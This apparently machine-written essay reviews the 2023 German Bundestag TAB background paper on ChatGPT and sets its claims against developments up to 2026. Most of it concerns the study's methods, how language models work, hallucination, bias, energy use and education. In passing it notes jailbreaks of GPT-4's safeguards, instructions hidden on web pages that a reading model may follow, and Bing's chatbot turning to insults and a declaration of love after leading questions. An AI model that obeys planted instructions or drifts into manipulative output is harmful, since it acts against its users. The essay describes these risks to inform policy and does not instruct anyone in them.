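# The 2023 background paper on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag

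## How the paper came about and what it is based on

On 21 April 2023, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, after its German name) published a background paper by Steffen Albrecht on ChatGPT. TAB advises the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, on science and technology. The American company OpenAI had opened ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public less than five months earlier. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a computer model that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. In about 90 pages, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing"; Albrecht 2023) explains to members of parliament how such models work, where people might use them and what could go wrong.

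### TAB and technology assessment

Technology assessment (TA) studies the possible benefits, risks and side effects of a technology to inform public decisions. The US Congress created an office for it in the early 1970s, which prompted a debate in Germany about doing the same. Little came of that debate until 1989, when the Bundestag resolved to set up its own office, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European offices that do this work for parliaments. The office, TAB, started in 1990 with a three-year pilot phase, and the Bundestag made it permanent in March 1993, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*.

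The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), has run TAB for the Bundestag under contract since 1990. According to the Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, the office was kept outside parliament's own administration for closeness to existing expertise, administrative flexibility and a smaller risk of party-political influence. The current contract lasts until 2028, according to KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023).

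TAB's client is the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment (the research committee). It decides what TAB studies, mostly at the request of other committees, and approves the final reports, while TAB's director is responsible for the scientific findings, according to ITAS's *TAB*. Neither the Bundestag nor KIT may give the staff instructions on this work. In an interview reprinted in TAB's *Working method*, Kai Gehring, as committee chair, stressed that all parliamentary groups commission and adopt the reports by consensus. Having the client approve the reports it orders is an obvious weak point in TAB's independence. The consensus rule should help somewhat, since it prevents a governing majority from ordering or suppressing a study alone.

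Albrecht (2024), who also wrote the background paper, describes what such an adviser claims to be in a later essay, *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*. He uses the term "honest broker", from a book by the American political scientist Roger Pielke. Unlike an advocate, who argues for one course of action, an honest broker lays out the available courses and what is known about each, and leaves the choice to the politicians. For technology assessment, Albrecht writes, this means looking at opportunities and risks with as little prejudice as possible, and counteracting hype, exaggerated expectations and one-sided interests. It also means drawing on several disciplines and on the people a technology affects, because acceptance and everyday use matter as much as engineering.

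### Ten weeks from commission to publication

ChatGPT spread faster than any online service before it. One million people signed up within five days, and by early February 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to press reports. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. Albrecht opens with a list of texts that ChatGPT had produced by spring 2023, including speeches in the European Parliament and several German state parliaments. The federal research ministry had used it to answer a Bundestag member's written question and disclosed this only afterwards.

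The study then moved quickly:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **1 February 2023:** TAB held an online workshop on it with staff of ITAS.
- **10 February:** The research committee commissioned the study.
- **14 March:** OpenAI presented GPT-4, the successor model.
- **15 March:** TAB held a second online workshop, with colleagues from the EPTA network.
- **24 March:** Albrecht stopped taking in new information, apart from a few exceptions.
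- **21 April:** The paper appeared, five days before the committee's public hearing on the subject.

According to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023), the committee wanted a technical, social and ethical analysis with a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training. The focus on education was also practical, because TAB could attach the new study to its existing monitoring project on artificial intelligence in education. The committee members responsible for technology assessment, known as the rapporteur group, also asked for a focus on ChatGPT itself. Albrecht focused on the free version on OpenAI's website and also considered GPT-4 and related models.

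The paper was published ten weeks after it was commissioned, and its cut-off came only six weeks after the commission. OpenAI released GPT-4 ten days before the cut-off and withheld its technical details. The paper's account of GPT-4 therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own documents and from first impressions, while most of the independent research it cites concerns GPT-3, from 2020, and the first versions of ChatGPT. One of the few additions made after the cut-off is Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT at the end of March.

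### A quick method for a moving subject

In a normal TAB project, the team reads, consults experts and then recommends to the committee which outside specialists should write reports on the main issues. According to EPTA, these external reports are a central element of the work. For the ChatGPT paper, there was no time to commission any. Albrecht relied mainly on literature research, together with the two workshops and several public events on ChatGPT. Colleagues at TAB, ITAS and the partner offices helped, but he alone takes responsibility for the result.

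Researchers had studied language models for years, but outside technical questions they had published little about ChatGPT. Albrecht therefore used online media and social networks more than TAB usually does, drawing on what people who had tried the system wrote about it. He calls this a crowdsourcing approach. He wanted to collect critical questions and gather as much knowledge and experience as possible in a short time, and he acknowledges that established scientific evidence was not the first priority.

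Albrecht reports that users could still get round the safeguards of GPT-4, citing a tweet of 16 March, two days after the model's release. No journal could have published the claim that quickly, but no reviewer had checked it either, and readers can't learn from it how often the trick worked or on which requests.

The approach also made the paper's coverage depend on what people were discussing. The committee had asked about vocational training, but the paper has little on it because Albrecht found it underrepresented in the debate. He left out primary schools because only a few interested teachers in Germany had taken up the subject there. These gaps don't show that ChatGPT mattered less in vocational training or primary schools.

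### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The paper draws on journal articles, company reports, newspaper stories and remarks from webinars. Albrecht does not grade these sources by strength, though he often notes their limits, sometimes only in a footnote. Separating the types of source helps because they support very different conclusions.

**Technical studies and tests** are the most reliable material. They can show whether a particular model can do a particular task, but they are much weaker evidence about the next version. For instance, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to improve its mathematics after the first reports of arithmetic errors, and Albrecht notes that he could not check whether the update had helped. He also calls the findings on strengths and limits provisional because developers build these models largely by trial and error, and even experts who understand their construction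 cannot fully explain or predict their behaviour.

Albrecht cites critics of benchmarks, the standardised and mostly automated tests developers use to compare models. These critics question whether an automated test captures how a system behaves with a human user. They also suspect that some test questions were already in the training data, in which case a good score may partly reflect memorisation. Outsiders could hardly check this for GPT-4 because OpenAI kept the details of its training data secret.

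**Reports from early use** can show a legislator that something is possible, but not how common it is or whether it will last. For example, the science-fiction publisher Clarkesworld received so many submissions after ChatGPT's release that it stopped accepting stories. This shows that a flood of machine-written text can happen, but it is only one case. Albrecht considers it too early for well-founded statements about experience with particular applications. He quotes pupils from a single article on how they use ChatGPT, and warns in a footnote that this evidence is anecdotal, possibly out of context, and shaped by what journalists found worth printing. He adds that the teachers who speak up in the debate do not necessarily represent teachers in general.

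A **scenario** describes what could follow if people put a system's capabilities to a certain use. The paper has five: an assistant inside office software, a chatbot for people with mental health problems, automated journalism, chatbots as a replacement for search engines, and a chatbot that answers citizens' questions for public authorities. They are not forecasts, and the paper does not assign them probabilities.

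A scenario can reveal considerations that no test would. In the mental health case, Albrecht starts from the hope that chatbots could reach people who cannot find a therapist. Studies already existed for some older chatbots that follow fixed rules, but the therapeutic value of language models was largely unclear. He then questions the starting point. A chatbot looks like a solution if the problem is a shortage of therapy places, but if one asks why more people are falling ill, technology might turn out to be one of the causes of stress. This argument is about how to frame the issue, and whether it is right does not depend on how good the chatbot is.

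**Expert testimony** fills many of the remaining gaps. Besides published interviews and essays, Albrecht cites oral remarks, for example by the computer scientist Ute Schmid at a press briefing in January and by the linguist Emily Bender in an online talk in March. Such testimony can show where informed people disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement. The experts disagreed even on the basic question of whether the models interpret a question or only imitate the form of an answer. Some of them also had a stake in ChatGPT, since part of the paper's explanation for its success comes from the OpenAI employees who built it.

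### Questions in place of recommendations

TAB normally tries to end with options for action, concrete measures that parliament can consider, and TAB's *Tasks and goals* lists them among the office's duties. Albrecht treated them as secondary in this paper. He writes that because the technology was young and changing fast, the aim was to derive questions that could guide further observation and study. This could then provide a basis for assessing which measures might be necessary.

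The paper offers a list of questions, which is less than the range of choices the honest broker usually provides. This fits the evidence, because anecdotes and scenarios are reason enough to keep watching a problem but a weak basis for drafting a particular law. Albrecht does come close to a recommendation in his summary, which limits responsible use to fields where users can judge the quality of the results or where factual accuracy matters less.

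The other declared purpose was to help readers see past the hype. The committee's former chair Ernst Dieter Rossmann had already asked in 2018, in a passage reprinted in TAB's *Client and addressees*, for technology assessment to turn the "boundless hype" around artificial intelligence and similar technologies into a factual debate. Albrecht takes a fairly mild view of hype. He writes that it draws attention to a technology and starts a public discussion, but often brings inflated expectations and then disappointment, as with voice assistants such as Alexa. He also worries that people who argue over what a chatbot can do may overlook the conditions under which companies develop and deploy it, or neglect other technologies that would achieve more in the long run. Even so, he sees the lively debate about ChatGPT as an encouraging sign that society can respond to disruptive inventions.

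The paper has seven chapters. After the introduction, the second chapter explains the technology, the hardware and the companies behind it, and the third covers strengths, weaknesses and foreseeable developments. The fourth describes possible uses in business, health care, journalism and public communication, and law and public administration. The fifth is devoted to education and research, in line with the committee's commission. The sixth deals with data protection, copyright and sustainability, and the seventh sets out the questions for further debate.

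### Albrecht's later reflection

In the 2024 essay, Albrecht says, much as he had in the paper, that the aim at so early a stage was to give an overview of what was known from as many perspectives as possible. He writes that a year after ChatGPT's release, nobody could yet foresee how far the social consequences would go. The hype in the mass media had given way to specialised discussions in the fields concerned. Visits to ChatGPT's website had also fallen over the summer of 2023, which he took as a sign of saturation, but the lull did not last.

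The "double challenge" in the essay's title is that technology assessment has to study language models and might also use them for part of its own work. Most of that work consists of finding texts, evaluating them and rewriting the results for a particular audience, which is close to what the models are built for. Albrecht thinks a model could search more literature, in more languages, than a human team can, and draft the routine parts of a report when time is short. The office had just produced a 90-page paper in ten weeks, so it had good reason to be interested in such help.

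As of late 2023, he nevertheless doubted whether such offices should use the models outside experiments. Some of his reasons concern the systems of the time, which left out relevant points when summarising, needed laborious checking, and left users unsure what happened to confidential data. Those objections weaken as the systems improve. Other reasons concern the adviser's role. He argues that weighing policy options takes judgement that comes from experience and values, and that models that reproduce existing patterns may miss new perspectives in society. He also cites a study that found a left-liberal tendency in ChatGPT's answers, which would be a concern for an adviser to all parliamentary groups even if every fact were correct.

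## How language models work and where they fail: technical studies and tests

Several of the weaknesses that Albrecht lists follow from the way ChatGPT produces text. ChatGPT runs on an artificial neural network, a kind of program loosely inspired by nerve cells. The network consists of mathematical functions, which the developers choose and arrange in layers so that the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. Each function weights its inputs, and training sets these weights, which are called the network's parameters.

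### From a question to an answer

When a user types a question, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The numbers pass through all the model's layers to produce one new token. The program adds this token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The program chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Albrecht sees this as a problem for public authorities, because citizens must be able to understand how an official decision was made.

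Older networks processed text one word at a time. In 2017 a team at Google presented the transformer, which processes a whole sentence or paragraph at once. Its main innovation is attention, which calculates how strongly the words in a text relate to one another. In the sentence "The bank that my parents had used for thirty years raised its interest rates", attention can connect "bank" with "interest", ten words later, and so identify the bank as a financial institution. Transformers also suit graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. This made much larger models practical, such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers.

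The model also bases each new token on the conversation so far, up to a limit of about 3,000 words in the ChatGPT of early 2023. This lets a chatbot follow a dialogue, but it also lets small deviations build up. The journalist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing a long series of leading questions about feelings and wishes, and it eventually produced insults and a declaration of love. Microsoft then limited conversations to five rounds and later raised the limit to 15.

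### Training on text and on human judgements

Training began with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text, meaning text without added explanations or categories. It learns to continue a text as a person might, much like autocomplete on a phone. For GPT-3, OpenAI used 300 billion tokens from web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia. Nobody marked these texts as reliable or unreliable. The material for ChatGPT ended in September 2021, so the model had no information about later events.

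A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor conversation partner. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it with human feedback:

1. People wrote example answers to a range of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and people ranked them.
3. A separate model learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer.
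4. The language model produced new answers, the separate model scored them, and training shifted the parameters towards answers with high scores.

Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, credited the conversational data with a large part of the improvement.

Albrecht's account contains two errors. He describes this whole procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a form of supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with a given correct answer, which fits the first step. The last step is reinforcement learning because the model learns from a score for its own output instead of from a correct answer. The paper's summary also gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens as the figures for ChatGPT's model, but these belong to GPT-3. The main text correctly says that ChatGPT was built on the later GPT-3.5 family. A member of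 parliament who read only the summary would have missed this difference, although it hardly affects the paper's argument.

### Arithmetic, logic and the dispute over understanding

Early testers found that ChatGPT made arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers, and struggled with logic problems. In an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, it answered that 10 kg of iron is heavier than 10 kg of feathers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report in *TruthfulQA* that GPT-3 also made arithmetic mistakes, giving 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 instead of 152,643. Albrecht notes that ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded as plausible as its right ones.

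Albrecht doesn't find such errors surprising in a model that learned mainly from text. But the testers were looking for failures, so their examples don't show how often the model fails. One of his main sources here, Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), deliberately collects failures.

Researchers disagreed about what the errors meant. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistical pattern without reference to meaning. Noam Chomsky and co-authors argued in 2023 that the models cannot form abstractions, such as general laws about the things a text describes. Other researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Deep Ganguli and Jason Wei, attributed the ability to interpret a task to the sheer number of parameters and amount of training data. On that view, larger models might develop further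 abilities.

Albrecht reports that GPT-3 could do many tasks without specific training, and that the quality of its answers hardly depended on whether the request resembled its training text. This is difficult to explain as mere repetition. But Albrecht also reports that Ethan Perez and colleagues had found tasks on which performance fell as models grew.

Tests can settle only part of the dispute. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having been tickled, whatever it scores on an exam. The claim about abstraction can be tested, because it implies that there are things the models cannot do.

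That claim has not held up as a general limit. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a text that only sounds like a proof would fail. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

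According to Alpöge's description in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the proof was not the work of a model alone. Training for models like Claude also involves much more than predicting text. Chomsky and his co-authors may have been right about the ChatGPT of early 2023, but Albrecht relayed their view as a limitation of language models in general.

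### False beliefs and invented facts

Albrecht relies on a systematic test to support the claim that language models are often wrong about facts. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. One question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help.

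The largest GPT-3 model, given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, had the best result of any model, with 58% of its answers truthful. A human participant with internet access reached 94%. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, from a family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

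Lin and colleagues explained this by distinguishing two sources of error. A model may not have learned its training text well enough, as with the multiplication, in which case a larger model should do better. But if people often write something false, a model that imitates them better will repeat it more often. They therefore expected fine-tuning with a different goal to help more than increasing size alone.

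Albrecht reports that, before fine-tuning, larger models give factual answers less often. He doesn't mention how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried the first batch on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more. The 58% is therefore not GPT-3's accuracy on ordinary questions, and telling a committee that the model was wrong 42% of the time would be a mistake.

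The scoring also favours models that say little, because "No comment" counts as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers than the smaller ones. The best model gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, and the human 87%. Still, the selection of questions does not seem to fully explain the effect of size. The effect appeared in several model families, and the larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but no misconception.

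Even after fine-tuning, ChatGPT could invent facts and references to support them, because the training rewarded giving an answer. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that seems plausible but has no basis in the underlying data. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days because it presented inventions as scientific facts.

The biologist Carl Bergstrom, whom Albrecht cites, objected to the word "hallucination" because it makes a consequence of design decisions sound like an illness. He also argued that more time and effort would not solve the problem, and that only new approaches in AI research might.

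The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with its AA-Omniscience test. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly. If a model fails to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gave 177 wrong answers and declined 123 times, while a rate of 4% means that it gave 12 wrong answers. The rate does not show how many questions a model gets right, so a model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher rate and still make fewer errors overall.

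Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Albrecht's warning still applies to some of the best models more than three years later. But the spread suggests that a developer can reduce guessing a great deal, which fits Bergstrom's point about design decisions better than his pessimism about fixing them. These figures don't show whether Google needed the kind of new approach he had in mind.

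### Social bias

Albrecht uses "bias" to mean a distorted representation of groups or views. He reports that researchers found biases concerning race, gender and religion in GPT-3, and cites *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), by Abubakar Abid and colleagues, among other studies. Journalists soon reported similar problems in ChatGPT, although Borji observed that later versions were less prone to them. Pranav Venkit and colleagues found implicit prejudice against people with disabilities in two older models, BERT and GPT-2.

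Albrecht gives no figures for how often biased answers occurred. His evidence justifies testing a system before an authority uses it, but it isn't enough to compare models with each other or with human officials.

He also discusses where bias comes from. Xavier Ferrer and colleagues showed that certain groups on the online forum Reddit were prejudiced about gender, religion and ethnicity. OpenAI had used links from Reddit users to select web pages for training GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models could plausibly have picked up bias this way, but prejudice on a forum does not prove that the pages its members link to also contain prejudice.

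Cleaning the data can also introduce bias, because a filter against offensive language may remove text that reflects how a marginalised group speaks. Bias may also come from fine-tuning, and researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's political leaning came from fine-tuning or from the training text.

Albrecht distinguishes harm to a group's image from unequal treatment of individuals. He illustrates unequal treatment with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after an automatic translation turned his Facebook greeting "good morning" into "attack them". The police released him after the mistake came to light. Albrecht attributes the error to the system's poor representation of Arabic, so the case illustrates weak performance in one language at least as much as prejudice.

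### How much energy training takes

According to Albrecht, training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh of electricity, roughly the annual consumption of 400 average German households. He gives emissions in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The last column below shows his emissions figures divided by his electricity figures.

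| Model | Parameters | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (t) | Tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 | 0.43 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1,066 | 380 | 0.36 |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 456 | 40 | 0.09 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 | 30 | 0.07 |

GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, are almost the same size, but training GPT-3 caused about 18 times the emissions. It used three times as much electricity, and each MWh caused about six times the emissions. Albrecht describes the other models as less energy-hungry than GPT-3, which obscures the larger factor, emissions per MWh.

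The difference per MWh comes mainly from the power supply. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, from which the GPT-3 figures come, calculate as follows:

- **Electricity in kWh** = hours of training × number of processors × average watts per processor × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000
- **Emissions in tonnes** = kWh × kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kWh ÷ 1,000

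The GPT-3 figures imply 0.429 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the US average given by Patterson and colleagues. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports only 0.057 kg per kWh for the French grid used to train BLOOM. At the US rate, BLOOM's 433 MWh would have caused about 186 tonnes of emissions. *LLaMA* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) applies one US average to all the models it compares, so that the comparison is fair.

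Even for BLOOM, whose developers published their data, total emissions depend on what is included. Luccioni and colleagues estimate 24.7 tonnes for the electricity that the processors used in training, and 50.5 tonnes when idle equipment, cooling and hardware manufacture are added. Albrecht's 30 tonnes probably include only part of this overhead. The team had also trained and tested other versions first, so Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *BLOOM* that the final training run caused only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing.

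In a footnote, Albrecht mentions other estimates of the energy used to train GPT-3, ranging from about 189 to 1,404 MWh. The higher figure comes from a conference talk by the language technologist Hans Uszkoreit. The lower one comes from *Carbontracker* (Anthony, Kanding and Selvan, 2020), which divided the number of calculations in GPT-3's training by the processors' maximum speed and assumed 250 watts for each processor. Patterson and colleagues used a measured average of about 325 watts. This difference in power explains a factor of only 1.3 in the nearly sevenfold gap between their estimate and *Carbontracker*'s, so most of the rest must come from running time. Processors rarely reach their maximum speed in practice, which makes the estimate of 189 MWh much too low.

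Albrecht had little to report on the energy used to answer users' questions, although this may be the larger part of a model's energy use. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on a server for about 18 days, using 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or about 4 watt-hours each. At that rate, about 110 million requests would use as much electricity as BLOOM's training. ChatGPT's 100 million monthly users would have passed that number in a month if they had averaged just over one question each. The comparison is rough, since about three quarters of the server's electricity went into keeping the model ready, and a busier service would need less per request.

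Training language models has become far more energy-intensive since GPT-3. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 emitted about 15,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 27 times the figure for GPT-3. The estimate relies heavily on inference because OpenAI withheld the details. The same method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM, well above the published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

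Following Bender and colleagues, Albrecht questioned whether language models should grow further, given their remaining weaknesses, because he expected too little progress to justify the resources. He underestimated the progress, as the Riemann proof shows, though better training methods and outside tools contributed to it along with size. His concern about resources looks stronger now than in 2023. Whether the results justify the energy is a political judgement that can't be settled by a proof or an emissions estimate.

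### Three forecasts that came true

Despite the fast pace of change, Albrecht named three trends in the technology, and all of them continued.

The 2023 background paper anticipated that models would handle more than text. GPT-4 could already describe images, and Google had just presented PaLM-E, which processes a robot's sensor data as well as language. As of late 2026, leading models normally work with images and sound.

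He also expected developers to connect language models with other systems that make up for their weaknesses. OpenAI had just announced plugins, through which ChatGPT could send a calculation to the search engine Wolfram Alpha or an email through the automation service Zapier. This was probably his most useful forecast. Leading models now work as agents that search the web, run programs and act in a user's accounts, and a proof checker such as Lean is another such outside tool. Search has also made the 2021 cut-off in the training data much less of a limitation. In a footnote, Albrecht pointed out that an attacker can hide instructions on a web page, and that a model that reads the page may follow them. Such an attack is more dangerous when the model can send emails or spend money than when it can only write text.

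The third trend was towards smaller and more efficient models, as Albrecht's overview already showed. Meta's largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, little more than a third of GPT-3's number, but Meta trained it on more than four times as many tokens. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that some of the smaller versions could run on a single graphics processor, and hobbyists got a reduced version to work on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Capable models now run on ordinary laptops. Albrecht hoped that smaller models would also save energy. They often do for a given task, but companies also kept building larger ones.

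## Education, research, media and democracy: reports from early use and scenarios

Albrecht finds the excitement about ChatGPT in schools and universities surprising, because a system known for inventing facts is not an obvious choice for such a sensitive field. Testers who asked ChatGPT twice for literature on inflation got quite different recommendations each time, and at least one of the works did not exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

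### Learning with a chatbot

Albrecht quotes pupils who asked ChatGPT to explain material in more detail, used it to shorten routine work and gain time for thinking, or copied its answers into their English homework. Learners could also ask it to outline a topic or write practice questions. The online service Quizlet was turning its vocabulary trainer into a tutor that adapts to the learner's progress.

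Critics feared that learners who leave too much work to ChatGPT would never learn to write well or to judge information, and that working with a machine would crowd out learning with others. Albrecht questions this, arguing that motivating learners is part of a teacher's job, that teachers can supervise work in class, and that most learners see why they need to practise.

Later research has tested this fear by examining learners without AI after they had studied with it. The IHK, Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, summarises one such comparison in a paper on AI in education. Learners who had used AI did worse in the exams, but when the AI acted as a tutor and only showed ways to reach a solution, their learning did not suffer. This second-hand account from a business organisation is weak evidence, but it suggests that Albrecht put too much weight on motivation. Even a willing learner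 may practise less if the chatbot supplies the finished answer.

According to a technology assessment published by the Austrian parliament, the benefit of AI tutors likewise depends on a teaching concept, working infrastructure and data protection. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, a 2025 research synthesis for Germany's education ministry, warns that individual findings are highly provisional because the technology changes quickly.

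It was also unclear who would benefit most. Strong pupils had gained more than weak ones from earlier digital tools. A chatbot might do the opposite by helping children who get little support at home, but Albrecht reports that early observations pointed to a widening gap. He adds in the Helmholtz interview *What ChatGPT means for education and science* that teachers had told TAB much the same. These were impressions rather than measurements, and the question is still open. In bildungsklick's *KI in der Bildung* (2026), Tomi Neckov, who heads the teachers' association VBE, gives his informed opinion that AI will not automatically make education fairer.

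### Teachers and schools

Teachers hoped ChatGPT would relieve them of routine work. It could suggest lesson plans and exercises, or prepare the same material at several levels of difficulty, which Albrecht considers especially promising. Some university teachers used it to draft counter-arguments for students to answer. Teachers still had to check everything, because ChatGPT did not follow any particular curriculum.

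Albrecht was more sceptical about grading. Experts thought that AI could not yet mark essays, and exam regulations usually require a human examiner. He therefore considered it far-fetched that one AI system might grade what another had written. By autumn 2026 this was much easier to imagine. According to *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, 7% of German teachers surveyed had already given grades by AI without checking them, and 70% thought pupils' use of AI could hardly be controlled. The survey doesn't show whether teachers used AI to grade essays that pupils had written with AI. The 7% may also be too low, since few teachers will want to admit it.

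Data protection was the main obstacle for schools and universities as institutions. OpenAI required parental consent for users under 18, and it was largely unclear what the company did with the data. Some schools used a teacher's account or invented user details, while others used intermediaries that passed no personal data to OpenAI. Administrators could also use chatbots to write course descriptions or advise students, but this carried risks. A college at Vanderbilt University in the United States used ChatGPT to write to its community after a shooting at another university and later apologised.

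Schools have adapted slowly. In 2025 the Telekom-Stiftung, a foundation that monitors AI in education, found that schools were still mostly experimenting with familiar tools such as ChatGPT. It attributed this partly to a lack of skills and partly to caution. More AI applications for schools have since become available, especially from German-speaking countries, according to bildungsklick's *Neuer Trendmonitor KI in der Bildung erschienen*. Yet only 57% of the teachers in the Bitkom survey said their school had clear rules on AI, more than three years after Albrecht urged institutions to revise their rules.

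TAB also continued its longer study of AI in education, to which it had attached the work on ChatGPT. According to TAB's project description, *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education*, TAB commissioned two expert reports and chose to focus on vocational training, which the 2023 paper had largely left out. It planned to submit the final report for approval in the third quarter of 2025. The project description contains aims and methods but no findings. According to the description, findings take time because researchers need more examples of use and more results from other projects before they can analyse tangible effects.

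### Exams, detection and bans

Albrecht reports that ChatGPT could pass standardised exams in medicine, law and computing. But the computing study, by James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues, dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and tested Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Albrecht adds in a footnote that ChatGPT did not pass the Bavarian school-leaving exam, and that a trial bachelor's thesis written almost entirely with it failed because of "serious defects".

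When a model passes an exam, it shows that the exam is vulnerable, and later models only make it more so. Even an exam that a model fails is safe only until the next model arrives. The leading models of late 2026 help to prove famous conjectures, so a school-leaving exam is no longer a serious obstacle for them. This also weakens Albrecht's argument that handing an exam over to ChatGPT would be a poor strategy because its factual errors could lead to a bad grade.

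Examiners can't observe knowledge directly, so they use written text as a stand-in. If a machine can produce the text, it is weak evidence of what the student knows. Plagiarism software doesn't help, because it searches for copied passages and ChatGPT composes each text anew. Developers had trained programs to recognise machine-written text, but these had not proved effective. A Bavarian centre for remote exams advised universities against using them because nobody could verify how they worked, so their results would not stand up legally. There were also data protection objections.

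Researchers were also discussing watermarks, patterns in a text that a machine can recognise but a reader doesn't notice. Albrecht told Helmholtz that watermarks were more promising, although the developers would have to cooperate. Students could still switch to a model without a watermark.

Without reliable detection, a ban is hard to enforce and mainly restricts honest students. Handwritten exams put some learners at a disadvantage, and secure online exams take a lot of effort and sometimes require video surveillance. Albrecht therefore presents alternatives: permitting ChatGPT openly, having students record or explain how they worked, or adding an oral exam. In the interview he calls a general ban "too sweeping". He also declined to sign the open letter of spring 2023 that demanded a six-month pause in training more powerful models, because he thought legislators could not act that fast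 and existing systems also posed risks.

He suggested that teachers discuss and grade the stages of an assignment, such as the question, the search for sources and the structure of the argument. He expected ChatGPT to be of little help with sources, which no longer holds for models that search the web. A conversation about the work is a more reliable test, because the student has to answer without AI. But it takes teachers longer than marking a finished essay, which offsets some of the time AI was supposed to save them.

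### Authorship, sources and the flood of papers

Several early research papers named ChatGPT as an author. The journals *Nature* and *Science* rejected this because only people can take responsibility for results. Researchers could use such systems if they disclosed it, a rule that depends on their honesty. Debby Cotton, Peter Cotton and Reuben Shipway at first concealed ChatGPT's contribution from the reviewers of their article on academic integrity, *Chatting and cheating*. Albrecht told Helmholtz that articles written with ChatGPT had not been very original so far, but that one could only judge those whose authors had disclosed its use.

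Another difficulty for research is that training separates ideas from their sources. Scholars need to know where an idea came from to give credit and to see which school of thought it belongs to. A model with web search can now point to a page, but this doesn't recover the sources of what it learned in training.

Albrecht also expected more publications. Language models shorten the time it takes to write a paper, and researchers already work under pressure to publish. Once some write faster, the others have to keep up, so the process reinforces itself. Reviewers could already barely examine the existing number of papers carefully. Some commentators hoped that the excess would finally become so obvious that the scientific community would have to deal with it.

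Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

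These figures fit Albrecht's expectation, but they don't show how much of the increase is worthless. Albrecht had also hoped that language models would help researchers who struggle to write in English, and any good papers these researchers can now submit are part of the same increase.

### Early cases from the media

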